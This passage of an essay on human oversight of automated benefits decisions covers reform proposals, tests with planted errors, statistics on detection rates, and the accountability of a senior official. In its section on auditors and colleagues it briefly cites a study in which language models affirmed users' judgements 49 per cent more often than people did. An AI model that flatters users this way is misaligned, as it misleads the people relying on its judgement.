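Suppose two offices make the same number of wrong decisions, and twenty claimants challenge each office. One office is fully automated, and ten of its claimants win by showing that no human was involved. The other has a caseworker who approves everything unread, but only two of its claimants win, because the rest can't get the records to prove it. Someone who studied only the twelve successful challenges would find ten against the automated office, and might conclude that the caseworker prevented wrong decisions when the caseworker had only made them harder to challenge.

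Researchers could test this by independently rechecking a random sample of decisions from both kinds of office, including decisions nobody contested, and counting how many people affected by wrong decisions had received an explanation, a correction or compensation. If a smaller share had received one where a caseworker had signed the file, that would be much better evidence for Green's argument than another scandal.

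## What would let an overseer and an organisation answer for a decision

The caseworker in the benefits office has too little time and information to judge most of the software's proposals, and the office doesn't know how often the software or the caseworker is wrong. A law that only requires someone to approve each file solves neither problem. Most suggested reforms therefore put new duties on the organisation rather than the overseer.

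### Evidence before the software goes into use

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify their software in writing before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm should be used in the decision at all, and that people can do the oversight it plans to assign them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the human's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs little discretion and the software has passed rigorous tests, Green accepts that the software could decide mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases,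 people should decide by default, using the software only where research shows that it helps them.

The benefits office is a mixed case because applying an income limit takes little discretion, but software that confuses people who share a surname and date of birth is not trustworthy. The office would have to test whether its caseworkers decide better with the software than without it. Green suggests starting with quick experiments with members of the public, then testing practitioners. The office could, for example, give caseworkers old files whose correct outcomes it knows, half of them with the software's proposals attached.

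These tests would give the office the knowledge it lacks. They would also make its leaders easier to hold responsible, because after a failure people would first ask whether the leaders should have adopted the software, not whether the caseworker was careful. Green would still hold caseworkers accountable, but only for what someone in their position could reasonably have done.

Public approval has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report on it, which the council discusses at an open meeting. But a council can judge whether a system is acceptable more easily than whether it is accurate, and voters may well like software that is harsh on claimants. The office would also be writing the report on software it already wants to buy. Tests have limits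 too, since caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would with a weekly target.

### Rules for the whole system

Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state which role the human is meant to play, and then to regulate the software, the people and the organisation together. A regulator could apply lighter scrutiny to companies that describe the role honestly, and fine those that refuse.

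Their models come from American safety law. Railway rules on systems that stop trains automatically require designers to allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, and use no more than seven colours on the display. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear regulator began to require that control room designs reflect what is known about human performance, and its guidelines now run to 563 pages. Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

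One railway rule would suit the benefits office particularly well. It requires companies to write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can compare them with what happens in service. Somebody could check an assumption such as "One caseworker will catch 80 per cent of wrong proposals at 2.4 minutes a file", and an office might be reluctant to sign it.

This approach also deals with conflicts that training cannot fix. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, a score that American doctors consult before prescribing opioids. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A caseworker with a weekly target faces a milder version of the same conflict, which only the office can remove.

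Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed regulation is expensive and easier to justify when failures can kill people. It is also easier to verify when the goal is simple. A railway regulator can count crashes, but it is much harder to measure whether a human has protected somebody's dignity. The benefits office has both kinds of goal. It can check whether the earnings belonged to the claimant, so the expense may be worthwhile there.

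### Auditors and colleagues

Democracies assume that some officials will be incompetent or self-interested, which is one reason for having elections, appeals and juries of twelve. Applying this institutionalised distrust to human oversight means somebody also checks the overseer. In the benefits office, an outside auditor could recheck a sample of the caseworker's decisions and publish the results, and an appeals body could reverse decisions. The caseworker would then answer to someone other than the manager who wants the queue cleared.

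Each safeguard has drawbacks. Replacing the auditor every few years makes it harder for the office to win the auditor over, but the office loses the experience each auditor has built up. Adding a second caseworker to every file doubles the cost, and when the two disagree, neither can outvote the other.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, focuses instead on the people the overseer works with. Professionals develop expertise partly by working with each other, and Banks worries that software whose output looks certain will discourage them from asking colleagues for advice. Good oversight therefore depends on how the people who use a system relate to each other, to its developers and to the people it affects. At the benefits office, caseworkers might compare doubtful files once a week and take questions directly to the engineers who wrote the matching rule.

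The essay sets out a theory and does not test whether such meetings catch more errors. Its evidence on isolation includes a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did. That finding has little bearing on software that only proposes stopping a payment. Overseers have given the idea some support, as participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with others doing the same job.

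Discussion can make it less clear who decided a case, so each file would still need one person's name on it. The auditor should stay out of the weekly meeting, because auditors who help settle doubtful cases end up checking their own advice.

### Measures for the benefits office

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) make the most detailed proposals for oversight in public benefits in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They drew on existing research and a workshop that included officials and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that research offers little guidance on which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices, so their recommendations are informed but untested.

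The table combines several of their measures with three others: detailed review logs, planted errors and a named senior official.

| Measure | What the office would do | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload limit | Cap the files per caseworker, and hire more staff as the number of proposals grows | Time for the caseworker to know the case |
| Independent first judgement | Have the caseworker record a view from the original documents before seeing the proposal | Knowledge, and reasons of the caseworker's own |
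| Review log | Save what the screen displayed, what the caseworker opened and why they decided as they did | A decision that outsiders can trace |
| Published rates | Report how often caseworkers override the software and how often appeals reverse the office | Something for outsiders to question |
| Fault reports | Let caseworkers report patterns of error to someone who can change the software and must reply | Knowledge and control for the office |
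| Planted errors | Mix known mistakes into the queue and count how many the caseworker catches | The office's knowledge of its own oversight |
| Named senior official | Make one person answer for the software, staffing and results | All four conditions, for the system as a whole |

Requiring an independent first judgement has some experimental support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which wrong advice from an algorithm swayed people less if they had made their own judgement first. But this requirement also takes away most of the time the software was supposed to save. At twelve minutes a file, the office would need five caseworkers for its 1,000 weekly proposals. It could reduce this work by requiring a first judgement only for proposals to stop or cut a payment. If there were 200 of those, one caseworker could handle them in a week.

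Fault reports cost less and could prevent more errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates the care needed by people with cerebral palsy. Front-line staff could correct each case by hand, much as Allegheny County's call screeners made up for wrong scores, but it would be better for them to report the fault to someone with more authority, who could correct the system.

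Claimants could report faults too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that when software matches records across databases, the people concerned can tell better than staff when a record is not theirs. They want benefit recipients to have a formal role in overseeing the software, with at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Recipients would need help with technical documents and payment for their time, which should not count against their benefits.

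Published override rates can do harm if a manager turns them into a target. If the manager demands that a caseworker override 5 per cent of proposals, or fifty a week, and the caseworker has found only twenty errors, the easiest way to meet the target is to reject thirty correct proposals. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest a safer use of the rate, which is to investigate when it suddenly drops.

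Reversals on appeal are harder to manipulate, but they cover only people who appeal. They can also understate errors, because hearing officers often defer to the software too.

### What planted errors can measure

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggested as a way of monitoring overseers, can reveal how many mistakes get through. Suppose the office adds ten proposals a week that it knows to be wrong. After two weeks the caseworker has seen twenty of them and rejected eight, so the estimated detection rate is:

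*d* = errors caught ÷ errors planted = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 per cent

Twenty errors is a small sample. A caseworker who catches 40 per cent of errors in the long run has about a one in eight chance of catching five or fewer out of twenty, and about the same chance of catching eleven or more. An office that disciplined caseworkers for the low score and rewarded them for the high one would mostly be responding to luck.

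The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, for larger samples with the same result. This is roughly the range of long-run detection rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated detection rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |
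| 400 | 160 | 40% | 35% to 45% |

Planting 400 errors at ten a week would take forty weeks, and by then the caseworker might have improved or stopped paying attention. A larger office could reach 400 sooner by pooling the results of ten caseworkers. The pooled figure would not identify the best or worst of them, but it would measure how well the office's arrangements work, which is what the office has to answer for.

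The detection rate also makes it possible to estimate the software's real errors. Suppose the caseworker rejects 58 genuine proposals in a week, and a colleague who rechecks them confirms that 20 were wrong. If *r* is the number of confirmed errors, then:

errors missed = *r* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d* = 20 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 30

The software therefore made about 50 errors, and 30 of them reached claimants. If the estimate of *d* is based on only 20 planted errors, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 71. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to 23 to 40, ignoring ordinary weekly variation in *r*. A court would need this independent estimate of the software's errors to interpret an override rate.

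The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the office plants obvious mistakes, the caseworker might catch 80 per cent of them but still only 40 per cent of the real ones. The formula would then give five missed errors when the caseworker had actually missed 30. An office that wants a flattering figure could easily get one this way, so an outside auditor should choose the errors, preferably by copying mistakes found on appeal.

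The auditor could instead recheck a random sample of approved files, which avoids artificial errors but takes much longer. If 30 of the week's 942 approved proposals were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain only about three errors, and rechecking it at 24 minutes a file would take a full working week. Twenty planted files would take the caseworker only 48 minutes, although somebody has to prepare them and make sure a planted stop never reaches a real claimant.

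Testing caseworkers with planted errors is already a form of surveillance, and logging every document they open adds to it. Caseworkers should at least know that the tests exist and what the office will use them for. Using the results to set caseloads and redesign the screen would be much fairer than using them to rank staff.

### A senior official who answers for the system

Canada's Directive already makes a senior official responsible for each automated system. A benefits office could go further by having that official sign a public statement of the caseload, the expected detection rate and the results that would lead the office to suspend the software. If the statement gave a detection rate of 80 per cent and the tests found 40 per cent, the official would have to fix the problem or explain it.

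This official could meet all four conditions for anchoring accountability. The statement makes the official easy to trace. The official controls the system if they can hire staff, change the contract with the provider and switch the software off. The tests and fault reports give them the knowledge they need. To meet the last condition, the official should answer to somebody outside the office, such as an ombudsman or a legislative committee.

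This arrangement has more argument than evidence behind it. Green's reasoning supports it, since leaders who have had to justify the software will find it harder to blame the people who use it. But a senior signature can become as routine as a caseworker's, especially if one official is responsible for forty systems. Officials also change jobs, so the duty should belong to the post, and each new holder should have to review and sign the statement.

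The official could also become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If ministers refuse to fund four more caseworkers, the official has much less control than the statement implies. Recording the request and the refusal would let an inquiry trace the decision to the ministers. The official should also be able to suspend the software without ministers' permission, because otherwise the official can only run an unsafe system or resign.

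### Slower decisions and the cost of delay

A caseload limit without more staff only creates a queue. If one caseworker may review 200 files a week and the software produces 1,000, 4,000 files will be waiting after five weeks. Someone waiting for a first payment might reasonably prefer a hurried review to none.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they cannot provide oversight in time. An agency would then pay some people who turn out not to qualify, and would have to decide whether to ask for the money back. But the agency, rather than claimants, would bear the cost of a backlog, so it would have a financial reason to hire reviewers.

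They warn that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency agencies hope for, and advise those without enough staff for long-term oversight to be extremely cautious about adopting AI. Suppose the benefits office employed eight caseworkers before it bought the software. It appears to save seven salaries if it keeps one reviewer, but a twelve-minute review requires five, so it saves only three. After paying for the software, the auditor and the appeals, it might save nothing, in which case it would be sensible not to automate.

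### Automating without a nominal reviewer

The office could also drop the approval step and spend the caseworker's time on people who object. Crootof and colleagues accept that other measures, such as audits and performance standards, may sometimes serve a legislature's goals better than a human in the loop. An office in the EU would need a law that authorises the automated decisions and provides suitable safeguards.

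This arrangement works well only if claimants can object before they lose any money. The office could write to each claimant whose support the software flags for stopping, name the employer and earnings found, and keep paying for thirty days. The claimant in the example would see at once that she had never worked for that employer.

Suppose all 1,000 weekly proposals are to stop payments and 50 are wrong. If 30 of the people facing a wrongful stop and 70 of the others reply, the caseworker has 100 files to review and can spend 24 minutes on each. Correcting 90 per cent of the errors in those files would prevent 27 wrongful stops, compared with 20 under the hurried review of every file. Claimants' replies would determine which files the caseworker examines, and claimants have information about their own earnings that the software lacks.

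The other 20 people would lose their support without any human looking at their files. Some of them will be too ill to open the letter or unable to read it, and they may be the people the mistake would harm most. The office could telephone those who don't reply, automatically send a caseworker the files of people it knows to be vulnerable, and restore payments in full when somebody objects late. It would also have to pay an extra month of support to people who no longer qualify.

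This arrangement suits decisions that depend on a fact the claimant can easily confirm or deny, but not discretionary ones such as whether to waive a debt. It is at least more honest than having a caseworker approve 1,000 files unread. The office could not tell a court that a human had considered each case, and would have to defend the software, the letter and the appeal on their merits.
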